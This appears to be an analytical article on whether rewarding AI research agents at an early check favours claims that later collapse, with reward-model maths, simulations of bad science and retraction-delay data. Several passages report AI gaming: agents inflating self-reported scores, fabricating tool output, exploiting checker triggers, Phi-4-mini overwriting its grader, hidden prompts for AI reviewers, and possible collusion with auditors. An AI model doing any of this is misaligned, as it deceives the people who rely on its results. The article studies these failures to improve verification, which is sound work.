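# Rewarding AI research agents at a fixed verification time: do their claims last?

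## AI research agents and the moment their results are checked

An AI research agent is an AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments or writes proofs, and reports the results with little human direction. Most such agents in 2026 are large language models with access to tools such as a code editor, a literature search and processors for running experiments. Their developers usually judge a result soon after it appears, using a test, a reviewer or a benchmark score, and often train the models on the same kind of judgement. But other researchers may need years to find that a published claim does not replicate, or that a step in a proof fails. A reward that depends only on the early check may therefore favour results that pass it but are later found to be wrong.

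Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, count a system as a research agent if it, rather than a person, chooses the next action in at least one stage of research. This definition excludes a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time while a human decides every step.

### What the agents do in late 2026

The most detailed public figures come from the companies that build the agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The agents wrote code, watched training runs and fixed broken infrastructure. High-level planning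 remained a minimal share of their output, and people still set the priorities and chose which results to pursue.

A second OpenAI report followed in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed without human intervention 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise may not be due to better agents alone. At Anthropic, by a different measure, the company's model Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, as The Rundown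 AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under supervision.

These percentages themselves come from early checks. For its September figures, OpenAI had an AI classifier decide whether each task had succeeded, using only tasks whose outcome it could establish. Success here describes how a task ended and doesn't show whether a finding from the task still stood months later.

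### From task to score to update

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and adjusting it so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final result passes a check. *VeriGate* (2026) contrasts this with a process reward, which scores the intermediate steps. Outcome rewards are reliable and hard to game when the checker is trustworthy, but they don't directly show which steps helped. Process rewards provide more information, but they usually come from another trained model, and training can exploit that model's biases.

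In one experiment in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B to improve a procedure that trains a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to solve mathematics problems. Qwen3-30B received the existing code and a request for a better idea, then wrote out some reasoning and an idea in plain language. A separate automated system turned the idea into a code change and ran the modified training for a fixed time. The reward was the smaller model's accuracy on a validation set (problems kept aside for scoring), or zero if the code crashed. The existing code reached 48.0% accuracy.

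To turn such scores into a change in the model, Si and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares attempts with one another. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) gives the central formula. Each attempt receives an "advantage",

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is its own reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Si and colleagues used groups of 256 ideas. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that a group held four. One idea raises accuracy to 0.60, two leave it at the old 0.48, and the last one crashes and scores 0. The mean is 0.39 and the standard deviation 0.23, so the advantages come to +0.91, +0.39, +0.39 and −1.69. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the text with positive advantages becomes more probable and the text that led to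 the crash less probable. A clipping rule discourages large jumps in a single update. The adjusted model then produces a new group of ideas, and the cycle repeats.

In this example, the two ideas that achieved nothing still scored above average because the crash lowered the average. Something similar happened in the real runs. Average accuracy rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, while the best idea in each round showed no clear upward trend. In a companion task on pre-training, two simple, dependable code changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 in the last. Si and colleagues attribute this narrowing to the reward, because ambitious ideas more often failed to run and the model shifted towards safe ones. Here the outcome reward favoured ideas that worked reliably when checked, which may or may not have lasting value. Si and colleagues did not test whether the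 winning ideas carry over to larger models or other datasets.

Other training schemes use different scoring but the same timing. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses a three-level reward that depends on what happened when another agent carried out the idea. In the main setting of *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), the reward applies only to the finished research proposal, and the model has to discover which steps lead to a good one. Each scheme has a verification time, when someone or something checks the result and settles the reward. The reward enters the update once, so if an idea passes the check but fails a year later, training has already reinforced it.

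### What a check can establish on the day

Five kinds of check account for most of the rewards and acceptances that research agents receive.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test score | The method works on examples kept out of its development | Other data, larger scale, and how many attempts came before the reported one |
| Unit tests (small automatic tests of code) | The code gives the expected output in the cases tested | Untested cases, and whether the code supports the scientific claim |
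| Rubric or AI reviewer | The write-up has the features that the rubric lists or the model favours | Whether the experiments took place and came out as described |
| Peer review | Specialists judged the manuscript sound enough to accept | Faults in data and code that they did not run |
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from the stated axioms and definitions | Whether the formal statement matches the claim made in words |

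The held-out score needs the most care, because agents make many attempts. In the usual arrangement, described in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), an agent trains a candidate model, asks for its score on a validation set, decides what to try next, and after T rounds reports the best candidate and its score. That score can overstate how well the candidate would do on fresh data, since the agent has had T chances to adapt to the quirks of that validation set. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, in which choosing the final entry by its hidden test score instead of its validation score raised the rate of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. It attributes the gap to agents gaming their self-reported scores and to the use of one validation set both to guide the search and to pick the winner. Bugs can also inflate a validation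 score. *FML-bench* (2026) measures overfitting by subtracting the improvement on test data from the improvement on validation data. A positive difference suggests overfitting, and a negative one suggests a harder test set. An untouched test set catches much of this on the same day, but it usually comes from the same source as the training data, so it can reveal little about how the model would do on data from other sources.

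AI reviewers have different weaknesses. Ding and colleagues report that a strong language model, used as a judge, agrees with human preferences about 80% of the time. Such judges also give higher scores to text they recognise as their own, and audits have found AI reviewers rewarding confident overclaiming. A developer who trains an agent against such a reviewer partly trains it to satisfy these biases. A manuscript can also contain hidden instructions for the AI reviewer.

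Human reviewers are harder to steer in that way, but they can examine only what the authors supply. Ding and colleagues audited 24 working research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run. A referee therefore could not have exactly repeated the work of most of these systems.

Ding and colleagues rank checks in eight levels, according to whether a pass guarantees truth and how easily a system could pass without being right. Formal proof checkers such as Lean are at the top, executable tests are second, expert human judgement is sixth, and a model's own judgement is at the bottom. Even Lean certifies only the statement as someone wrote it in formal language, and cannot check whether that statement faithfully translates the theorem announced in the abstract.

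### How a claim can fail later

Some claims were false from the start, even though the agent obtained them honestly. For example, a bug may have inflated the score, or the agent may have reported the best of many noisy runs. Independent replication tends to expose such errors, if anyone attempts it.

Fabrication is a separate problem. Ding and colleagues describe models that write plausible tool output instead of calling the tool. The resulting report looks like real work. Execution logs are the surest way to detect this, because a made-up number can happen to be close enough to the truth to survive a replication.

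Some claims hold only for the data or model tested, so whether they last depends partly on how broadly the agent words them. In the study by Si and colleagues, one agent found that a simpler training rule beat standard GRPO, and Si and colleagues limit the finding to their own experimental setup. That narrow claim could hold indefinitely, but the broader claim that the simpler rule is better might fail on the next dataset.

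The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI released a batch of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. An error like this invalidates a proof without showing that the theorem is false, and a repaired proof may still establish the theorem.

All four count as collapse, but different kinds of evidence reveal them, and at different speeds. A claim survives if it still stands at a stated later date. A weakness of this measure is that a claim nobody has re-examined also survives. Anyone comparing survival rates therefore has to check whether both sets of claims faced the same scrutiny.

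### Three senses of "incentive"

People who worry that early rewards encourage fragile results may have any of three mechanisms in mind. The first is training, as described above, in which the update makes whatever earned reward more likely and the change persists in the weights. The second occurs when a finished model is instructed to raise a score and tries to do so, with no change to its weights. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) gave two commercial coding agents such a task. In its first study, the score could not distinguish a better algorithm from memorised evaluation data, so for the second the experimenters set aside 107 recordings for testing, told the agents that a hidden set existed, and did the final scoring themselves. The third mechanism concerns companies, since a developer can gain customers, investment and prestige by announcing a result, whatever its models were trained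 on.

Evidence about one of these mechanisms does not carry over to the others. Si and colleagues used their automated scoring system in two ways. Using it as a reward to train Qwen3-30B improved the average idea but not the best one. They also used it to give feedback to models that were not being trained further. These models saw earlier ideas and scores in their prompts and proposed new ideas, which led to a recipe with 69.4% accuracy against the baseline's 48.0%. The two set-ups used different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training, but it is a reason not to infer the effects of one mechanism from the other. An agent that memorises test data when told to maximise a score may have learned to do this in training, or may be following a badly written instruction.

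The developer's incentive requires a different kind of evidence. OpenAI set the goal of a research intern, measured its own progress and declared the goal met. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* likewise reports the company's figures about itself, and its index of AI-led work relies partly on ratings that Claude generated. Outside assessment helps only up to a point. The nonprofit evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted, as confidential, most of the evidence that weighed most heavily in the assessment. None of this shows that the figures are wrong, and even a wrong figure in a company's announcement would not show that reinforcement learning had taught a model to produce fragile claims.

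Comparing two reward schemes that use the same amount of computing, money and expert time could show whether settling rewards at the first check favours claims that are less likely to last. One scheme would settle the whole reward at the first check, while the other would make part of it depend on what comes to light later. The resources have to match because a scheme that simply funds more checking should catch more errors regardless of when it gives the reward. Of the claims that pass the first check under each scheme, the comparison would measure the share that still hold up at a stated later date, after equal scrutiny.

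## Theory: what a single check at a fixed time selects for

A small model shows when a reward settled at the first check encourages fragile claims. Suppose that an agent can choose between strategies, meaning ways of producing research claims. Each attempt costs c, in money or computing time, and passes the check with probability p. A claim that has passed then survives with probability s. A budget B pays for B/c attempts, so if each pass earns a reward of 1,

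expected reward = (B/c) × p

expected surviving claims = (B/c) × p × s.

The reward does not depend on s. If two strategies have the same cost and pass equally often, they earn the same reward, even if 95% of the claims from one survive and only 40% of those from the other. An agent that maximises reward is therefore indifferent to whether its claims collapse. It prefers fragile claims only where the fragile strategy has the higher p/c, because getting those claims past the check has a lower cost.

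Such cases are easy to find, because a laxer check raises p and lowers s at the same time. Take the simple case in which true claims survive and false ones collapse. Let b be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, w the chance that a true one passes (the test's power), and α the chance that a false one passes. Then

p = bw + (1 − b)α and s = bw / p.

An agent that raises α, for instance by testing on data that leaked into training, passes more often and earns more, but the number of surviving claims per attempt, p × s, stays at bw. Care can also raise p. Buggy code often crashes, so an agent that debugs its experiments will pass more checks and produce sounder results. An early reward therefore already encourages debugging.

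If the check is conclusive, every claim that passes survives, so there is no gap between reward and survival. If s is below 1 but equal for all strategies, the reward overstates the number of lasting claims but still ranks the strategies correctly. Few checks are conclusive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checks, cites an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that reported 4,833 problems, including statements so empty that proving them shows nothing.

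An experiment with 16 agents in *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) fits the idea of indifference, because the agents did the checking they needed to pass and not much more. Eight agents faced enforced checks, and all eight recalculated their headline numbers from saved inputs, as the checks required. Only one of the eight unchecked agents did so. Leaving aside the fresh rerun that the rules also required, the groups differed little on four other kinds of verification, with eleven acts against eight.

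### Careful and quick work on the same budget

Suppose the same budget covers either 10 careful attempts or 50 quick ones. Careful attempts pass the check 30% of the time, and 95% of the claims that pass hold up later. Quick attempts pass 20% of the time, and 40% of the claims that pass hold up later.

| | Careful | Quick |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 | 50 |
| Passes | 3 | 10 |
| Surviving claims | 2.85 | 4 |
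| Collapsed claims | 0.15 | 6 |
| Reward if paid at the check | 3 | 10 |
| Reward after taking back payment for every collapse | 2.85 | 4 |

A reward at the check strongly favours the quick strategy. Taking back the reward for every collapse narrows the difference but does not reverse it, because the quick strategy also produces more claims that survive. With a total penalty of L per collapse, the quick strategy earns 10 − 6L and the careful one 3 − 0.15L. The careful strategy therefore earns more only when L exceeds 7/5.85, or about 1.2 times the reward for a claim.

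Whether such a penalty is desirable depends on how much harm a collapsed claim does. If it did none, the quick strategy would be better for science, with four lasting results instead of 2.85. But *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that later work builds on false results, which wastes computing and physical experiments. If each collapse does damage equal to a fraction h of the value of one surviving claim, the quick strategy is worth 4 − 6h and the careful one 2.85 − 0.15h, so the careful one is better once h exceeds about 0.2. The penalty has to exceed the reward by the same amount, because taking back the reward leaves the agent rewarded only for surviving claims, and the rest of the penalty accounts for the damage.

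Undetected collapses raise the required penalty, and any scheme with a deadline will miss some because a flawed paper can stand for years. If reviewers find half of the collapses, the penalty has to be about 2.4 times the reward. If they find one in ten, it has to be about 12 times. These figures assume that reviewers catch the same share of collapses from both strategies. If quick work produces many minor claims that nobody re-examines, the penalty would have to be even higher.

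The result also depends on whether computing or time is limited. The careful strategy passes more often per attempt, 30% against 20%. GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, does not penalize an attempt for the computing it used unless the developer adds a penalty or a time limit. Training that gave every attempt ample time could therefore reinforce careful work, even with the same check. The quick strategy wins when many attempts share a fixed amount of computing or time, as when a company divides its computing between projects or an agent has a few hours to run as many experiments as it can.

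### Reporting the best of many tries

An agent can also get more passes by repeating a test. Suppose 10% of the hypotheses it tests are true, a true one passes 80% of the time, and a false one passes 5% of the time. Of 1,000 hypotheses, 80 true ones and 45 false ones pass, so 36% of the hypotheses that pass are false.

Now suppose the agent tests each hypothesis ten times and reports only the best result. Nearly all of the 100 true hypotheses pass at least once. Each false hypothesis has a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of doing so, and about 361 of the 900 pass. About 78% of the hypotheses reported as passing are now false, although each test is as strict as before.

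Repeating a test does not always produce more passes than testing new hypotheses. With ten tests, an agent that tested ten different hypotheses once each would pass 1.25 times on average, while one that tested a single hypothesis ten times would pass 0.46 times. Repeating is better only when preparing a new hypothesis takes more effort than about 2.3 tests, or when the task fixes the hypothesis in advance. AI research agents often meet both conditions, because a user assigns them a question and rerunning a test with another random seed takes little effort.

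*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examined this kind of selection in systems that carry out whole research projects. The experimenters had the systems log every trial and identified in the logs five distinct candidates per project that a system could choose from. With five independent tries in the example above, about 67% of the passes would be false. Real candidates share data and code, so their errors are not independent, and the true effect could be smaller or larger.

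An independent repeat, even on the same day, would remove much of this problem. If every reported pass in the ten-try case had to pass one new test with the same error rates, the share of false passes would drop from 78% to about 18%. The repeat must not share the flaw that produced the first pass. For example, if the evaluation data have leaked into training, running the test again on those data will reproduce the error.

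### How poor methods spread without intent

So far an agent has chosen its strategy to maximise reward. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, showed that nobody needs to make such a choice. Their computer model contains 100 laboratories whose members never cheat. Each laboratory has a level of effort, e, and a power, W, which together determine its false-positive rate:

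α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

At the starting values, W = 0.8 and e = 75, the rate is 5%. Lowering effort to 15 raises it to 20%. But effort takes time, so a laboratory with an effort of 75 starts an investigation in 62.5% of time steps, compared with 76.5% for one with an effort of 15. One in ten new hypotheses is true. Journals accept all new positive results and no new negative ones.

In the pass-and-survival model with these numbers, the careful laboratory publishes about 7.8 papers in 100 time steps, of which 5 are true. The careless one publishes 19.9, of which 6.1 are true. As in the budget example, careless work yields slightly more true results, and it also yields almost five times as many false ones.

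After each time step, one of the older laboratories closes. The model then draws ten laboratories at random, and the one with the highest total pay-off founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with occasional small changes. Over a million steps, average effort fell and false discoveries came to dominate the published results. When Smaldino and McElreath held effort constant and let power change, laboratories evolved until every test came out positive.

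They then made conditions very favourable to replication. Journals accepted every replication, and a laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing. Effort still declined. It declined more slowly when a quarter or half of all investigations were replications, but it eventually fell to its minimum. A penalty of only 1.2 times the reward was enough in the budget example, but a penalty of 100 times was not enough here because the laboratories with the highest pay-offs were the ones copied. With enough replication, careful laboratories did better on average, but the highest pay-offs went to careless ones that escaped detection by luck, so a system that promotes only its top performers will keep promoting them.

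*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the model from its written description and reproduced most of the results. It also found a coding error in the original that had stopped a laboratory's replication rate from affecting what it did. In the corrected version, laboratories first turned almost entirely to replications, because journals always accepted them, and put less and less effort into them. Once effort was low enough, careless new research was rewarded more, and replication declined again. The original's main conclusion still held. The corrected results are also a reason for caution about rewarding replications by number, because a replication is itself a claim that someone can produce carelessly.

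Other assumptions lead to a similar result. According to *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility*, a separate model by Higginson and Munafò found that scientists do best for themselves by spending most of their effort on small, novel studies with a statistical power of only 10% to 40%. Smaldino and McElreath expect their own result to hold as long as negative results are harder to publish or lower effort increases output. Making negative results easier to publish could therefore help. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) asked how common or prestigious negative results would have to become for this to help. They discuss registered reports, for which a journal reviews the research plan and commits to publishing the study whatever it finds, so that a false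 positive no longer improves the chance of acceptance.

### When careful checking is scarce

The models above hold the check constant, but a flood of submissions can weaken it. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, suppose that reviewers thoroughly verify a share q of papers and judge the rest by appearance. An author spends a share e of their effort on making the work true and the rest on making it look good, and tries to maximise

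f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e).

The function f is the return on honest work, and this return grows more slowly as e rises. γ measures the return on polish when nobody verifies. If reviewers verify everything, the second term disappears and all effort goes into honest work. Otherwise the author does honest work until a little more of it would add only as much as the same amount of polish, which happens where f′(e) = (1 − q)γ.

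Suppose f(e) = ln(1 + e) and γ = 1. With half of all papers verified, the author still puts all effort into truth. With a quarter verified, the share falls to a third, and with none verified it falls to zero. If a writing tool doubles γ, honest effort is zero even with half of the papers verified. The drop to exactly zero depends on the shape of f. If a paper without any honest work is worthless, the first bit of honest work raises the author's reward so much that authors always do some, though perhaps very little.

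Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, add reviewers' incentives. In their model, low-effort papers designed to be accepted increase reviewers' workload, overloaded reviewers skim more, and skimming makes such papers easier to publish. Under the same rules, a field can then settle into either a good stable state, where most authors explore and most reviewers read carefully, or a bad one, where most authors don't explore and most reviewers don't read carefully. A temporary boost to careful reviewing could therefore have a lasting effect if it moved a field far enough from the bad state towards the good one. Liu and colleagues chose illustrative numbers instead of estimating them from real conferences, so the model does not show which state any field is in.

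### Selection among laboratories and training of a model

Reinforcement learning resembles this process closely enough for the same mathematics to apply. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a check that makes random errors. Let x be the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, and let J = w − α, the difference between the pass rates of right and wrong answers. Training changes x at the rate

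dx/dt = −η (J/σ) x²(1 − x)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and a poor check only makes this slower. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. The equation belongs to the same family as the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in which a type spreads when it does better than average. In experiments on Python programming, training helped or harmed the model according to the sign of J, as the equation predicts.

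This seems to contradict Smaldino and McElreath, in whose model false results spread even though J is well above zero for both the careful laboratory (0.75) and the careless one (0.60). In Rad and colleagues' model, the choice is between right and wrong answers to a given problem, and the check's error rates are fixed. Smaldino and McElreath's laboratories cannot tell in advance which hypotheses are true. They differ in how carefully they test, and less care raises α. A research agent can vary both its answers and how carefully it tests them, so training could make false results more or less common, depending on whether the agent finds better answers or easier ways to pass the check.

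In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this on sums of decimal numbers, using a deliberately corrupted checker. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final accuracy. Errors that the model could learn to trigger were much worse. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. Accuracy was 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning and reached 64.3% accuracy. The false-pass rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes.

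Ordinary faults may be less dangerous than planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models with existing program tests that accept some bad code. On average, training did not increase the share of false passes, and in one family it fell slightly. The paper also notes that an average can hide individual tasks on which a test is easy to fool. Together these results support the conditional version of the theory, in which an imperfect check does serious damage only if the model can find an easy way to pass it.

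Training also differs from selection among laboratories in how it treats luck. GRPO uses every attempt and compares its reward with the group average, whereas Smaldino and McElreath's model copies the best of ten laboratories. A penalty that lowers the average reward for careless work should therefore discourage it in training, even though such a penalty failed to do so among laboratories. But a developer who trains many agents and releases only the top scorer can again select a careless one that escaped the penalty by luck.

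### Goodhart's law

Economists and computer scientists often discuss these effects as Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical patterns tend to break down once governments rely on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, all of which can affect research agents.

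The regressional form needs only random error. If a score equals true quality plus noise, the highest scores tend to combine high quality with lucky noise. For example, if quality and noise follow normal distributions with the same spread, a result that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better. A higher score still indicates a better result, but the difference in quality is smaller than the difference in score. Reporting the best of ten tries is one example of this form. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the form to picking basketball players by height alone, and notes that statistical correction handles this form best.

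That reassurance fails if some errors are very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme quality, the highest scores go with lower quality. The same may well be true of machine-learning research, where leaked test answers can produce a near-perfect score and honest improvements are usually small.

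In the extremal form, optimisation leads to conditions where the measure no longer works. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a wind gauge may become unreliable in winds above its design limit. Similarly, an agent that tunes a training method on a very small model may find a setting that works only at that size.

The causal form arises when someone changes a measure without changing the quality it usually accompanies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, but rewarding length produces long answers whether or not they are informative. An AI reviewer that favours papers with many extra experiments could similarly lead research agents to add experiments whether or not they improve the paper.

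In the adversarial form, the agent manipulates the measure for its own ends. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this form out in 2022 because its models were not capable enough, but some models now are. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that graded it. By the end of the experiment, it did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems.

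A later check brings fresh data, so it can catch results that came from lucky noise and methods that fail under new conditions. It protects less against manipulation if agents can influence the later check too. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that agents that propose ideas might collude with the agents that audit them.

### Patel's argument that science gives its verdicts too late

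In *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* (2026), podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that major theories can take decades or centuries to confirm or reject, and that the better theory may do worse on the evidence of its day. He is responding to the common expectation that AI will excel at science because models have improved so fast in programming and mathematics. In those fields, automatic checks can supply the reward for training, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

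One example is the idea that the Earth circles the Sun. Ancient Athenians rejected it because it implies stellar parallax, a small yearly shift in the apparent positions of the stars. Friedrich Bessel first measured this shift in 1838. Copernicus's version of 1543 was no simpler than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system and predicted the planets' positions less accurately, so a reward for accuracy would have favoured Ptolemy's.

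Patel also compares two planets whose orbits did not match predictions. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846 almost exactly where he had calculated. The same reasoning about Mercury suggested a planet named Vulcan, which does not exist. Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. Another example is William Prout's 1815 proposal that atomic weights are whole numbers. Chlorine's weight, about 35.5, seemed to contradict it until scientists realised almost a century later that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. Patel concludes that developers cannot easily use reward to train a model to make big conceptual breakthroughs, and that a community of AI scientists would need stubborn members who pursue unpopular ideas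 for decades.

Only one of the examples, Vulcan, resembles a fragile claim that gained support and then collapsed. Copernicus's and Prout's ideas failed an early check and later proved fruitful, so in the pass-and-survival model they have a low p and a high s. In Rad and colleagues' terms, Patel is describing cases where J is negative, because the check passes the old theory more readily than the better new one. Escrowed credit and clawbacks could not have helped Copernicus, because they apply only to claims that have passed. A retroactive reward could have, if someone had kept a record of the rejected idea.

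The best reply to Patel is that many sound results can be checked without a long wait. Anyone can run a faster program and time it, and a proof checker can confirm a formal proof at once. You et al. note that even when experts take months to verify a major proof, they then know with near certainty whether it holds. This reply doesn't refute Patel's conclusion, which concerns big conceptual breakthroughs, but it does show that the essay's title is overstated. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) helps to distinguish results that can be checked quickly from those that can't. A software agent can test its code immediately, whereas an agent that analyses a fixed set of data can only try one statistical model after another on the same evidence. The second agent needs a new experiment, which may take anywhere from an afternoon to ten years, depending on the field.

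Useful evidence can also arrive well before a claim is settled. Astronomers accepted that the Earth moves before 1838. Copernicus's theory explained without special additions why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, and it implied the phases of Venus that Galileo saw in 1610. Patel acknowledges this but notes that Tycho Brahe's rival system, in which the Sun circles the Earth and the planets circle the Sun, implied both as well. Scientists chose between the two systems partly by judgement, which Patel thinks nobody understands well enough to turn into a reward. A model might learn some of that judgement from historical examples without anyone writing down the rules, but it could also learn the prejudices of the scientists who supplied the examples.

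A model also does not have to train on the slow problems themselves. Practice on tasks with quick answers might teach it to design controls and notice errors, and those skills could carry over to questions that take decades to answer. Patel's examples are not evidence for or against this, because they concern how long verdicts take, not what a model can learn from other tasks.

The word "disproportionately" also implies a comparison with people. Human scientists receive jobs and grants long before it is clear whether their theories hold up, and Smaldino and McElreath's model describes how that can affect their methods. People may still pursue a wider variety of ideas, since some persist with an idea for reasons that have little to do with reward. In Rad and colleagues' model, training concentrates on whichever correct approach was most likely at the start, even when the check is good. Si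 and colleagues saw a similar narrowing in their runs. This supports Patel's call for stubborn AI scientists more than it supports the claim that late verdicts make training useless.

A reader who commented on Patel's essay argued that the main difficulty is that scientists disagree about the goal itself. Accuracy favoured Ptolemy's theory, while a preference for explanations with fewer special additions favoured Copernicus's. A developer could address delay by giving the reward later, but where scientists dispute what makes one theory better than another, someone still has to decide what that reward should measure.

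## Retraction records: how long flawed papers stand

A retraction is a formal notice, usually from a journal, that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. The paper normally stays online with the notice attached. Both are dated, so retractions provide a large record of how long it took to find that claims were unreliable after they had passed a first check, peer review. Most studies of retractions use the Retraction Watch database, which is now distributed by Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) counted 62,735 retracted papers in a copy of the database dated 30 October 2026. The record mostly concerns work by people, because AI research agents are too new to have a long one, but it still gives a rough idea of how long a reward would have to be delayed to take retractions into account.

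### From publication to retraction

In *Slaying the Undead*, Joëts and Mignon (2025) measured the time from publication to retraction for 25,480 retracted research articles from the database, covering 1923 to 2023. The mean was 1,045 days (nearly three years), and the median was 640 days (about 21 months). Journals retracted a quarter of the papers within 285 days and another quarter after more than 1,387 days. The standard deviation was 1,225 days, and one paper stood for 81 years before it was retracted.

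A few very long delays raise the mean but hardly move the median. For example, if five papers are retracted after 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 15 years, the median is 2 years and the mean is 4.3. The median is more useful for deciding how long to hold back a reward, because half of the recorded retractions have appeared by then.

*The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 107 million works published from 1992 to 2021 and listed in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work. About 31,000 of them had been retracted. In the last decade, the median delay before retraction was about two years, with a 95% confidence interval of one to three years. This fits Joëts and Mignon's result but doesn't independently confirm it, because both studies took their retraction dates from Retraction Watch.

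### Reasons and fields

Joëts and Mignon also fitted a model in which each characteristic of a paper multiplies its expected time to retraction. Compared with papers withdrawn for unspecified reasons, those with data problems took 51% longer to retract, those with plagiarism 12.5% longer and those with faulty results about 4% longer, while those with referencing errors took 17% less time. An investigation by the journal or publisher added 16% to the time to retraction.

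Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, examined 2,047 retracted papers in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and found a bigger difference between reasons for retraction. Retraction took 47 months on average for misconduct and 26 for error. Much of this gap comes from repeat offenders. Papers by authors with more than five retractions had stood for 52 months on average, against 28 for the rest. Once an institution catches someone fabricating data, it often reviews that person's earlier work, so the delay for an old fraudulent paper may depend mostly on when somebody first suspected its author.

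Journals sometimes retract papers sooner for misconduct than for honest error. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* reports an average time to retraction of 1.4 years for misconduct and 2.3 years for honest error. Mass retractions in 2023 explain this reversal of the usual pattern, since 222 of the 271 nursing papers retracted that year had been published the year before.

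Differences between fields are harder to establish. Joëts and Mignon sorted journals into 24 fields and found no statistically significant differences overall. But they compared every field with geography, which supplied only about five papers (0.02%), so they could easily have missed a real difference between medicine and computer science. In their simulation, journals retracted half of a stock of flawed papers within 834 days in interdisciplinary fields, 1,224 in the life and applied sciences, 1,619 in quantitative and empirical research, and 2,204 in the humanities and social sciences. All of these times exceed the 640-day median in the actual data, so the order of the fields is more credible than the number of days.

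### Why recent papers look faster than they are

Average retraction delays look too short for recent papers because their slow retractions have not happened yet. In 2013, Steen and colleagues reported an average delay of 49.8 months for papers published up to 2002 and 23.8 months for later ones. They had searched PubMed in May 2012, so their data could include a paper from 2010 only if its journal had retracted it within about two years, whereas a paper from 1990 had had 22 years. Steen and colleagues pointed out this limitation themselves.

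Statisticians call this problem right-censoring, though strictly a dataset containing only retracted papers is right-truncated, because papers still awaiting retraction are missing from it. Suppose the true median time to retraction stays at two years, with the same chance of retraction every month. The observed median would be 1.9 years for ten-year-old papers, 1.5 years for five-year-old papers, and ten months for two-year-old papers.

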